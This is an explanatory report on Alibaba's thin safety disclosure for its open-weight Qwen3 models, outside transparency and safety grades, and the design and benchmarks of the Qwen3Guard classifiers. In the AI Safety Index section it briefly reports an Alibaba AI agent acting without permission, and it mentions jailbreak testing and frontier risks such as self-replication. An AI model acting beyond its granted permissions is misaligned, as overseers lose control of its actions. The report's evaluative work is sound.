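# Safety documentation for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and the Qwen3Guard release

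## What Alibaba said about safety when it released Qwen3

The Qwen Team at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, develops Qwen3, a family of large language models released on 29 April 2025. The models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds), run them on their own hardware and modify them. Alibaba published detailed results on how well Qwen3 reasons, writes code and handles languages, but almost nothing on how it responds to harmful requests. In September 2025 the company released Qwen3Guard, a family of separate guard models that classify prompts or responses as harmful so that an application can block them. The Qwen3Guard report also included some information about the safety of Qwen3 itself.

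### The models and their reach

Qwen3 comes in eight sizes. Six are "dense" models, which use the whole network on every piece of text and range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The other two are "mixture-of-experts" models, which activate only part of the network at a time. The smaller has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active, and the flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion, with 22 billion active. All eight can either answer at once or first write out their reasoning step by step, which the team calls "thinking mode". In its launch post, Qwen offered the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including for profit.

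*Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race* (Ding, 2025) presented the release as part of a race, describing a "breakneck pace of development" in China after the success of DeepSeek, a rival Chinese developer. Some software developers welcomed the models and how Alibaba released them. *Qwen 3 offers a case study in how to effectively release a model* (Willison, 2025) praised the licence and the range of sizes, from models that should run on an iPhone to one that fits on a well-equipped laptop.

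In its Qwen3 press release, Alibaba (2025) reported over 300 million downloads of the Qwen family and more than 100,000 derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The company suggested using Qwen3 in phones, smart glasses, autonomous vehicles and robots.

### Why documentation matters more for open weights

A company that offers a model only through its own website or programming interface can still filter requests, watch for misuse, retrain the model or withdraw it after launch. A company that publishes the weights gives up most of this control. It can post a corrected version, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can train it further, including in ways that weaken its refusals. The Qwen3 launch post recommends several tools for running the models locally, where requests don't pass through any Alibaba filter. Alibaba also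 released "base" versions, which have been through the first and largest phase of training but none of the later training that shapes how a model answers users.

The people who build on such a model therefore depend on what the developer tells them. Developers usually publish up to three kinds of document. A technical report describes how a model was built and how it scored. A model card accompanies the model and describes its uses, limits and test results. A long card focused on safety is often called a system card. Any of these may contain safety evaluations, which measure how often a model produces harmful output or how much it could help someone cause serious harm. They may also describe red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

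Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had made a version of this argument a year earlier. It said that openly accessible weights speed up research and applications, and that it was "crucial to build safe and responsible LLMs" (large language models) to reduce the effects of misuse.

Outsiders can run any test they like on an open-weight model without the developer's permission, so they rely less on the developer's word than they would with a closed model. But they can start testing only once copies are in circulation, and they cannot determine from those tests what the developer put into the training data or took out of it. A small firm that puts the 4-billion-parameter model into a phone application is also unlikely to do its own red-teaming.

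### The technical report of May 2025

At launch, Alibaba gave capability benchmark results for only three of the eight models, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1*. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), published on 14 May, about two weeks after the weights, gave results for all eight. Its appendix lists separate scores for twelve languages, including Spanish and Thai, and adds a reading test in 80 languages.

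The word "safety" occurs once in the body of the report, in the description of the training data. The team built a system for labelling text and applied it to over 30 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words from which a model learns. The labels covered "educational value, fields, domains, and safety", and the team used them to filter the data and decide in what proportions to mix it. This may have removed a good deal of dangerous or abusive material, but the report doesn't define unsafe text or state how much the team discarded, so a reader cannot judge how much difference the safety label made.

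Safety is missing from the account of post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model how to respond. This is where one would expect to find it, because post-training is usually where a model learns to refuse. The two largest models, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, went through four stages:

1. The team first trained them on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. It threw out solutions that were wrong, repetitive, apparently guessed, inconsistent, mixed in language or too close to the test items. Harmful content is not on this list.
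2. The models then practised on 3,995 problems whose answers a program could check, in a process called reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.
3. Next they learned to answer without reasoning first. The examples covered coding, mathematics, instruction following, multilingual tasks, creative writing, question answering and role-play.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task.

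The fourth stage includes "preference alignment". *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives its aim as improving "helpfulness, engagement, and style" in answers to open-ended questions. This is narrower than in AI safety, where "alignment" often means making a system act as people intend and avoid harm. To score answers that had no reference solution, the team trained a second model, called a reward model, on data about which answers people preferred. People may well prefer a polite refusal to a dangerous reply, so this training could have added some caution, though the reward's stated purpose was engagement and helpfulness.

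The six smaller models learned mainly by imitating the two larger ones, a method known as distillation. They would have had to pick up any refusal behavior from the larger models in the same way. The team compared distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model and found that distillation gave better scores with about a tenth of the computing time, but it tested only mathematics and code. The report does not give readers enough information to check whether the smaller models, which are the most likely to run on personal devices, kept the larger models' refusal behavior.

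The same narrow sense of alignment governs the test results. Under the heading "Alignment Tasks" the team placed five benchmarks:

- IFEval checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a required length or format.
- Arena-Hard and AlignBench score the quality of answers to general questions, as a stand-in for human preference.
- Creative Writing V3 and WritingBench score writing.

In thinking mode, the flagship Qwen3 model scored 83.4 on IFEval, behind OpenAI's o1, and 95.6 on Arena-Hard, ahead of o1. But a model could earn such scores and still explain how to commit fraud to anyone who asked. IFEval rewards following instructions, which is useful, but it doesn't test whether a model refuses the instructions it should.

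The closest thing to a safety test in the report is CounterFactQA, an in-house benchmark of questions with false premises. The model has to notice the falsehood and avoid inventing an answer. The 32-billion-parameter model in thinking mode scored 50.4 after the second stage of training, 61.3 after the third and 68.1 after the fourth. This gain in reliability matters to users, but it concerns mistakes rather than harmful requests. The team's three other in-house tests tracked length control, mode switching and tool use during training. The report gives no results for refusals.

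The report contains no measurements of harmful output, no red-teaming, no list of risks and no section on limitations. The team did disclose some weaknesses in performance. It wrote that its last two training stages had lowered scores on hard mathematics and coding problems in thinking mode, a loss it accepted for the sake of versatility, and that thinking mode slightly worsened performance on very long texts. Its plans for future work include better data, longer contexts, improved architecture and more reinforcement learning for agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), but no safety research.

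### The launch post, press release and model card

The documents released with the weights in April add little about safety. In the launch post, Qwen wrote that the last training stage served to strengthen general capabilities and "correct undesired behaviors", which is the closest the post comes to a statement about safety. The examples given are instruction following, format following and agent capabilities, so an undesired behaviour here seems to be something like an answer in the wrong format. The post also presents Qwen3 as a milestone towards artificial general intelligence and "Artificial Superintelligence", systems that would match or surpass human abilities in every area, but does not mention any risk they might bring.

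In its press release, Alibaba listed "Enhanced Human Alignment" among Qwen3's key capabilities and explained it in terms of more natural creative writing, role-play and conversation. Neither the press release nor the launch post has a statement about safety testing or misuse.

The flagship's model card on Hugging Face uses the phrase in the same way. Qwen claimed excellent alignment with human preferences and cited creative writing, role-play, multi-turn dialogue and instruction following as evidence. For further details, including benchmark results and hardware requirements, the card refers readers to the launch blog post and to the project's code page and documentation. The launch post does not explain how the model handles dangerous requests.

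### What Alibaba had published about earlier models

Alibaba had reported on safety before it released Qwen3. Qwen's release log dates Qwen2 to June 2024 and Qwen2.5 to September 2024. The Qwen2 technical report, from July 2024, has a section headed "Safety & Responsibility". Yang and colleagues collected prompts prone to "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse. They tested these prompts on the largest Qwen2 model, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and recorded the percentage of harmful responses.

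| Type of request | Qwen2-72B | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 |
| Fraud | 2.41 | 3.40 | 8.49 |
| Pornography | 22.91 | 23.63 | 33.82 |
| Privacy | 2.47 | 3.37 | 15.03 |

Qwen2-72B did clearly better than Mixtral. Its lead over GPT-4 was less than one percentage point in each category where the two differed, and the section does not give the number of prompts, so the lead could be due to chance. The evaluation was limited in other ways. The researchers described it as multilingual but did not separate the results by language, and they did not say who or what judged whether responses were harmful. They reported results for only the largest of the five Qwen2 models. The four categories did not include help with weapons and cyberattacks, which safety evaluations of leading models now commonly cover. Still, the table gave a number for each category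 and a comparison with known models. The researchers also admitted that their model had "much room" to improve, above all on pornography.

The Qwen2 report also gives more detail about training. The team fine-tuned the model on more than 500,000 examples covering a range of skills, including safety. It also wrote a set of principles to follow and to avoid, and had language models produce some responses that kept to the principles and others that broke them, so that Qwen2 could learn from the contrast. The method is based on "Constitutional AI", which the American company Anthropic introduced in 2022.

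The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (December 2024) lists the qualities that the reward model was meant to detect during reinforcement learning: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and "debiasing", the reduction of unfair bias. The Qwen3 report, published five months later, no longer includes harmlessness among the stated aims.

Alibaba may have continued training its models to be safe without writing about it, and Qwen3 may well have inherited data and methods from its predecessors. Only the change in documentation is certain. A lack of means is unlikely to explain that change, since the team had prompts, categories and a procedure from the previous year. It could have added a similar table to the Qwen3 report, which already compared the model with rivals on more than 20 benchmarks.

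### Western releases in the same months

American companies sometimes published much more than Alibaba did and sometimes no more. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from 16 April 2025, is an example of full documentation. It reports how reliably the two reasoning models refused prohibited requests and withstood jailbreaks, and how often they stated falsehoods. OpenAI also tested whether they could give significant help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the improvement of AI systems, and concluded that neither model reached the level it calls "High" in any of these areas. The card includes findings from tests that outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, ran before release.

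Two days before that, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model, meaning one that advances the limits of what AI can do. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models the Qwen Team compared with its flagship, publicly available as an experimental release on 25 March and published a short model card about three weeks later. Alibaba's two-week delay in publishing a technical report was unremarkable by this standard.

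GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were closed models, however, and their makers could still change or withdraw them if a problem came to light. Llama 4, which Meta released on 5 April, is a fairer comparison because Meta published its weights. In the model card, Meta described red-teaming and named three areas of critical risk that it had examined: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; the safety of children; and cyberattacks. The account is mostly prose, with little that a reader could check, and it measures harmful output less well than Alibaba's own 2024 table. But Meta did tell developers which dangers it had considered, and it advised them not to deploy the model on its own. It also pointed them to protective tools, including its Llama Guard family of guard models, to which it added a new version at the end of April. Alibaba recommended no such tool in its launch post or press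 release for Qwen3, and it did not release Qwen3Guard until about five months later.

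## How outside assessors judged the disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023, scores AI developers on what they tell the public about their main models. Foundation models are large models, such as Qwen3, that others use to build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies, including Alibaba for the first time. Alibaba came tenth, with 26 points out of 100. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM came first with 95, and the image-generation company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI tied for last with 14.

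### How a company earns a point

Each of the 100 indicators is a question about disclosure, worth one point with no partial credit. Thirty-four cover the data, computing power and other resources that went into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. A company gets the same credit for publishing the water consumption of a training run as for publishing a risk evaluation. Alibaba's score of 26 therefore measures general openness, and the individual entries are more informative about safety than the total.

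Alibaba did not write its own report for the index, as seven other companies did, so the team searched Alibaba's websites, papers and code pages, with help from an AI agent and a Chinese-speaking colleague. The team assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, which for Alibaba was Qwen3. Two people scored every indicator separately and settled their disagreements by discussion.

The team then sent draft scores to all 13 companies, including those that had submitted nothing, and invited corrections. Scores rose by almost ten points on average at this stage. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), contains no reply from Alibaba. Some of the gap between Alibaba and the leaders may therefore come from the effort other companies put into responding. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports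 scored considerably higher.

### Twelve indicators without a point

Indicators 47 to 58 cover risks, safety measures and the decision to release a model. Alibaba scored zero on all twelve. One of them asks whether outside organisations evaluated the model before its release. For the other eleven, Wan and colleagues report how many of the 13 companies earned the point:

| What the developer has to disclose | Companies with the point |
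|---|---|
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Measured results of a risk evaluation, published with the model | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating that evaluation | 1 |
| The outside parties it contracts to evaluate risks | 5 |
| The safety measures it added in post-training | 8 |
| Which risk each measure addresses | 5 |
| How well the measures work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating that test | 0 |
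| How it protects the weights from theft | 8 |
| The stages of the release | 7 |
| The levels of risk that would delay or stop a release | 7 |

Alibaba did not publish a risk evaluation with its models, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did. Alibaba also did not name the risks it had considered, which was more unusual because nine developers named theirs.

The fairest comparison is with other developers of open-weight models. The index puts five of the twelve indicators under risks and five under mitigations (measures that reduce risk). Of these ten points, IBM earned nine, AI21 Labs six, DeepSeek two and Meta one. Alibaba was the only open-weight developer to earn none, though two closed developers, Midjourney and xAI, also earned none.

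For most of the twelve entries, the assessors wrote that Alibaba provided no information. They had looked in the technical report and on Hugging Face and GitHub. In the entry on risks, Stanford CRFM acknowledged "scattered references to general safety considerations" but found no systematic account of what Alibaba had considered.

A zero here means that Alibaba disclosed nothing on that item, though it may still have done the work. Under the scoring rules, a developer can earn the point on pre-release evaluation by stating that no outside organisation tested the model, and the point on thresholds by stating that it has none. Alibaba could have earned eight of the twelve points with such statements, without running any tests, so cost is a poor explanation for most of the zeros.

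The missing risk evaluation is more serious than the zero for protection against theft, because a company choosing a model for its customers could have used the evaluation's results directly. Protection against theft matters little for a model that anyone can download, though IBM, which also publishes its weights, earned that point.

### Where Alibaba did earn points

Alibaba scored much better on disclosing how Qwen3 works. It earned points for describing the model's basic properties, for publishing a configuration file detailed enough to rebuild the architecture, and for explaining which models it had distilled from which. It scored three out of four on the indicators for basic model information, while Google, OpenAI and Amazon scored zero. It also earned points for releasing the weights, listing the capabilities it had trained for, and publishing capability results.

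Alibaba met the indicator for capability evaluation but not the one for risk evaluation. The two have almost the same wording, and both cover whether the developer evaluated the model before release and disclosed the results at release.

This imbalance is common in the industry. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations and four published risk evaluations. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help to sell a model, while published risks could expose a company to lawsuits. That may well apply to Alibaba, but it doesn't explain why the company had published harmful-response rates for Qwen2 a year earlier. The assessors also noted that Alibaba had reported how far Qwen2's training data overlapped with its test questions, but did not do so for Qwen3. This information helps readers judge whether a model has merely memorised answers. None of the other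 companies earned the point for reporting it either.

### Whether the assessors considered Qwen3Guard

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced the index's results in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) on 9 December, more than two months after Alibaba released Qwen3Guard. Most of the work predated that release. The team prepared its report on Alibaba in May and June, scored it in July and August, and took responses from companies in August and September. It finalised the scores between September and December, so it could in principle have added Qwen3Guard.

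Qwen3Guard apparently did not count toward Alibaba's score, since none of the 100 entries in the Stanford CRFM report mentions it. It would have fit most obviously under the indicator on protections for outside developers, which lists a moderation tool or classifier as an example of what counts. Alibaba had already earned that point through a content moderation service sold by its cloud business and through protections against attacks on its servers, so adding Qwen3Guard there would not have changed the score.

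Qwen3Guard also could not have earned the point for risk evaluation, because that requires the developer to publish results at release. The assessors do not seem to have applied this rule strictly, since their evidence for the matching point on capabilities was the technical report, which came out about two weeks after the weights. But Qwen3Guard came out five months after Qwen3, when many people had already chosen a model and built on it. None of the other eleven indicators sets such a deadline, so Alibaba could still earn a point by, for example, listing the risks it had considered or describing its safety training.

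### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks experts to grade what companies do about safety as well as what they disclose. In the newest edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven reviewers graded nine companies. Alibaba Cloud, the division that develops Qwen, came sixth with a D-, scoring 0.87 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Anthropic came first with a C+.

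| Area | Alibaba Cloud's grade |
|---|---|
| Current harms | C- |
| Information sharing | D |
| Safety frameworks | D- |
| Governance and accountability | D- |
| Risk assessment | F |
| Existential safety | F |

One reason the reviewers gave was that Alibaba had no published safety framework, which sets out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Five of the nine companies had one. The institute also found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing policy. It attributed Alibaba's rating largely to the Chinese regulatory environment rather than to "independent safety leadership".

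Reviewers had some praise for Alibaba. They thought its models did better on safety benchmarks than expected. They credited the company with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to act against instructions, and with responding properly after one of its AI agents acted without permission. They also noted that both the Qwen team and Alibaba's security team work on safety.

These grades are only indirect evidence about Qwen3, because the institute assessed a later model, Qwen 3.5 Max. But they show that the gap in documentation persisted. More than a year after the Qwen3 release, the institute found no mention of evaluations for biological, chemical or cyber risks in Alibaba's published material on its flagship. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), also gave Alibaba a D-, with a slightly higher score of 0.98, and ranked it last of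 eight companies. Alibaba has since moved up only because xAI and DeepSeek fell below it and the French company Mistral entered at the bottom.

Alibaba did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, which asked about outside testing and internal safety teams, among other topics. Five companies did, including Alibaba's Chinese rival Z.ai. Responding is one of the 37 indicators, so not responding counted against Alibaba directly and also left the reviewers with less evidence. The institute acknowledges that it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose. Alibaba's F for risk assessment may therefore partly reflect how little it disclosed.

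### Whether open weights make up for missing documents

Alibaba could reply that the open weights gave the public something better than a report. This is a serious argument, because any refusal rates Alibaba published would have been claims by an interested party, and outsiders can use the weights to measure those rates themselves.

Wan and colleagues distinguish openness, meaning access to the weights, from transparency, meaning access to information. Their scores suggest that releasing weights does not in itself make a developer transparent. Open-weight developers scored higher on average than closed ones, but they fell into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30. IBM's example shows that a company can release its weights and still publish a risk evaluation that others can repeat.

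Outside testers can use the weights to answer only some of the questions that Alibaba left open. They can measure how often Qwen3 gives harmful answers, but they cannot find out which risks Alibaba considered, whether anyone examined the model before release, or what result would have led the company to hold it back. The effect of safety training is also hard to measure from outside, because doing so requires a version of the model from just before that training. Alibaba's base versions lack all the post-training, so a comparison would mix the effect of safety training with that of the rest of the post-training.

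When a developer leaves testing to outsiders, they need a way to report what they find. Stanford CRFM found no reward programme for finding flaws in Qwen3, no published procedure for reporting them and no promise to refrain from legal action against researchers acting in good faith. The terms of Qwen Chat, Alibaba's own chatbot, forbid users to jailbreak the service or probe its security. The Apache licence puts no such limits on people who download the weights, but they have no published way to report problems to Alibaba.

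The open-weights defence therefore holds for the model's behaviour but not for the decisions behind the release, which only Alibaba can describe.

### What Chinese law requires

A second defence is that Alibaba answers to regulators rather than to the public. China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require companies to register their algorithms and complete security assessments before they offer a service. They also cover the labelling of AI-generated content, records of training data and what a model must refuse. A national standard sets out how to do the assessment. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge compliance with the binding rules, according to the Future of Life Institute. Penalties under China's binding technology laws include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, and suspension of a service.

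These are heavier obligations than most American developers faced when Qwen3 came out. The institute cautions that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their government already tells them what to do. Wan and colleagues similarly note that some of their indicators may be based on a Western model of oversight. Alibaba's services may have been checked even though the company did not say so.

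But an assessment made for a regulator does not help a developer in another country decide whether to use Qwen3, and the launch documents contain no results from such an assessment. The duties also apply to services a company offers to the public in China, so they do little for someone who runs a downloaded copy elsewhere.

The rules also omit some of the gravest risks. According to the institute, no binding national regulation or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes human control. A draft standard from Shanghai lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the capabilities to watch for, but it is not binding. A reader could therefore learn something about ordinary harmful content from a model's compliance with Chinese law, but very little about these dangers.

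### What Alibaba had promised

Alibaba did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the best-known international pledge on AI safety, so any gaps in its disclosure would not break that pledge. Sixteen companies made the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to be open about how they applied them. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only signatory from mainland China.

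Stanford University (2025) reports that Google's long delay in documenting Gemini 2.5 led British lawmakers to question whether the company had kept its public commitments. Nobody could hold Alibaba to the Seoul commitments in the same way.

In December 2024, Alibaba joined other Chinese companies in voluntary pledges that covered safety testing and transparency in general terms. Stanford CRFM also gave it a point for taking part in the China AI Safety and Security Commitments Framework. Such pledges may do little to bind a company. One Future of Life Institute reviewer dismissed the commitments signed by Alibaba and three other companies without safety frameworks as "generic and used only as a reference". The Qwen3 documents fit poorly with a general promise of transparency, but that is less serious than breaking a specific promise to publish risk evaluations. The clearer criticism is that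 Alibaba did not follow a practice that some of its competitors had adopted and that it had partly followed with Qwen2.

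## How Qwen3Guard works and how well it performs

Qwen (2025) released Qwen3Guard on 23 September 2025, calling it the first guard model in the Qwen family. Willison thought it looked similar in purpose to Meta's Llama Guard. Like Qwen3, Qwen3Guard has open weights and an Apache 2.0 licence. It comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba says it supports 119 languages and dialects. On 16 October the team released test data and posted its paper, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), as a preprint.

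Each size has two versions. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete prompt or response and writes a verdict. Qwen3Guard-Stream checks a response while another model is still producing it. The launch post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3Guard*, recommends the Gen version for filtering datasets and for scoring responses during training. The team used this scoring to train Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a safer variant of one small model. Alibaba also sells a cloud service based on the same technology.

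Other developers have adopted the models. Qwen's Hugging Face page for the smallest Gen model showed 1.33 million downloads in one month in mid-2026. Mozilla.ai's guardrail library also supports the family, as its documentation page *Qwen3Guard* describes.

### The safety policy

The policy has nine categories of harm:

- violence, including instructions for making or obtaining weapons
- non-violent crime, such as hacking, theft and drug production
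- sexual content
- personal information shared without permission
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts, a broad group that runs from discrimination and hate speech to insults and defamation
- politically sensitive topics
- copyright violation
- jailbreaking, which applies only to prompts

Biological and chemical weapons, which the safety evaluations of several Western developers treat separately, have no category of their own here.

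The guard also gives each text one of three severity levels. Content is "safe" or "unsafe" if most applications would classify it that way, and "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or the application's policy. Developers can choose strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, or loose mode, which counts it as safe.

### How the team trained Qwen3Guard-Gen

The team fine-tuned existing Qwen3 models on more than 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, some annotated by people and some generated by language models. It produced prompts by giving language models a few examples from each category and asking for more. It paired many dangerous requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. The team got harmful responses from base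 models, which have had no safety training, because models with that training rarely write them.

Several Qwen models then voted on the label for each unlabelled text. The team checked the votes against a small sample labelled by people, using the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). A high F1 score requires both to be high. The votes scored above 90 out of 100, which is good agreement, but using them as labels means that Qwen3Guard learned what counts as harmful largely from earlier Qwen models.

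Few texts had a "controversial" label at this point, so the team created more in four steps:

1. It split the data into two halves.
2. On each half it trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. One came out strict and the other loose.
3. Each pair of models labelled the half it had not seen.
4. Where the two disagreed, the team marked the text as controversial.

The Qwen3Guard Technical Report contradicts itself on the second step. It first says that adding safe examples makes a model more permissive, then says that the team trained the strict model on extra safe examples. The method's logic still holds, because it needs only two models that disagree on borderline cases, but anyone trying to repeat the work would have to guess which statement is right.

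Finally, the team used Qwen3-32B to correct labelling errors, which raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average scores by about half a point to one point.

There is much less evidence for Qwen3Guard's claimed support for 119 languages than for its performance in English and Chinese. Chinese and English make up almost half of the training data, and the Qwen team used machine translation to extend the data to 15 other languages. The report's multilingual tests covered 40 languages for prompts and 17 for responses, so it has no test results for most of the 119.

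### Checking a response as it appears

Most chatbots show their answers piece by piece, so a guard that waits for the full text may act after the user has read something harmful. Running Qwen3Guard-Gen repeatedly on an unfinished answer is slow because it has to reprocess all the text each time. Qwen3Guard-Stream avoids this with two small classifiers, called heads, attached to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. One classifies the user's prompt, and the other assigns each token of the response a severity level and, where needed, a category as it arrives.

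To train the second head, the team needed to know where in each harmful response the harm began. They cut the response short after each token and had several models continue it from there. If Qwen3Guard-Gen classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial, the last token before the cut became a candidate. Qwen3-235B-A22B then checked whether the text up to that token was already unsafe, since a model may continue a harmless opening with something harmful. The team labeled the first token that passed both tests as the start of the harm.

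The system raises an alert only after two consecutive flagged tokens, which reduces false alarms. The team tested the timing on 813 responses in which annotators had marked the first harmful sentence. In about 86% of them, the guard's first flag fell in that sentence. The team had removed responses on which the annotators disagreed, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. On another 569 samples that included both a model's reasoning and its answer, the guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases.

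The Qwen team reports that Qwen3Guard-Stream is about two points less accurate on average than Qwen3Guard-Gen. The gap is wider for the smallest model in some tests. On prompts in 40 languages, its F1 score is 74.8 in the Gen version and 64.4 in the Stream version. Qwen advises using Stream with models that divide text into tokens the way Qwen3 does. Developers using other models have to convert the text first.

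### How Alibaba calculated the headline score

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter Gen model an average F1 score of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, the best earlier guard. As the report states beneath the results, the team averaged the better of Qwen3Guard's two modes on each benchmark. Neither mode scored 90.0 on its own, and the rival models had only one score per benchmark.

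| English prompt benchmark | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| **Average** | **86.2** | **86.3** | **87.0** |

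The averages for the two modes are recalculated here from the individual scores. With either mode used throughout, Qwen3Guard comes out slightly behind PolyGuard.

The team has a reasonable case for its method, because the benchmarks' creators disagreed about what counts as harmful and a guard with one fixed threshold cannot satisfy all of them. A developer who knows its own policy could choose the mode that fits. However, the team chose the mode for each benchmark after seeing which one matched the answers, which a developer can't do with unlabelled traffic. Some rival guards also have adjustable thresholds, which the team did not tune for each benchmark.

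The team's own experiment with the "controversial" label supports the same conclusion. A 4-billion-parameter version trained without the label averaged 85.8 on the same prompts, compared with 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode for the version trained with it. The label gave developers a useful choice of modes but did not make either mode more accurate on prompts overall.

Qwen3Guard's lead on English responses depends less on the choice of mode because, as the team observed, existing benchmarks are more consistent with one another on responses than on prompts. The reported average is 83.9, and strict mode alone reaches about 83.6. WildGuard-7B, the best of the earlier guards, averages 79.9. On responses in 17 languages, strict mode alone also beats PolyGuard, by about 77.2 to 74.0.

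For prompts in other languages, it is hard to predict which mode will work better, and a developer who relies on Alibaba's results alone could easily choose the wrong one. On RTP-LX, the multilingual prompt benchmark in those results, strict mode scored higher than loose mode in every language shown, often by a wide margin. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents another guard model, reports the opposite on a different multilingual benchmark, where the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode.

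### The "politically sensitive" category

Alibaba defines the category "Politically Sensitive Topics" as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, where it could deceive the public or harm society. As written, this definition covers disinformation but not criticism of a government. However, the instructions that Qwen3Guard-Gen receives with each text include only the category's name, not its definition. What it flags therefore depends on its training examples, which Alibaba does not list among the released files.

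Alibaba tested the category on its own Chinese dataset, PolST, with 1,412 prompts and 4,038 responses. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.6 on the prompts in strict mode. PolyGuard scored 48.3, the best result among the earlier guards, and Nvidia's NemoGuard scored 5.7. The report links to public copies of two of its other test sets but not to PolST, so outsiders cannot check what Alibaba labelled as harmful.

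Differences in policy probably explain more of this large gap than differences in skill. The rival guards have different lists of harms, and Alibaba built both Qwen3Guard and the test around its own. PolST also accounts for much of Qwen3Guard's apparent lead on Chinese prompts. Across all three prompt sets, Qwen3Guard's best-mode average is 85.1, against PolyGuard's 68.4. Without PolST, the averages are about 83.4 and 78.5, and strict mode alone falls just behind PolyGuard. On Chinese responses, Qwen3Guard stays well ahead even without the political set.

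Alibaba has a legal reason to care about political content. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that China's rules require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In the paper's experiments, Chinese-developed chat models were more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about another country. The paper did not study guard models, so this is only a reason to look for a similar pattern in Qwen3Guard.

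In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested guard models on prompts drawn mostly from Taiwanese chat logs and a popular forum. They found that regional political terms, local slang and the mixing of Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien were major causes of error in existing guards. This finding is about guards in general and does not show that Qwen3Guard has a political slant. Chu and colleagues also present their own guard, trained on data from the same sources as the test prompts. They consider Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label helpful but incomplete, because someone still has to decide what to do with the texts that receive it.

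Any guard model reflects its maker's views about acceptable speech. The Qwen Team acknowledged that Qwen3Guard's judgments may not suit local laws and norms, and that the guard cannot adapt to them by itself. Because each verdict names a category, a developer elsewhere can ignore the political flags. Changing which political speech the guard accepts is harder and would require retraining it.

### Results from other testers

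Tests on familiar benchmarks broadly support Alibaba's figures. *Exstill* (2026), whose authors trained their own guard models, reports scores for the smallest Qwen3Guard of 88.1 on English prompts and 82.2 on responses, almost exactly what Alibaba reported. But it uses the same best-mode averages, so it does not settle the objection to them. *Exstill* also found that two Qwen3Guard models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged content at rates of 17.8% to 29.2%, compared with 9.8% for one of the paper's own guards.

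*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), also from the developers of a competing model, ranks fifteen guard models by their combined results in a single run. The two larger Qwen3Guard models placed above Llama Guard 3 and an Nvidia guard of similar size, but below the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard.

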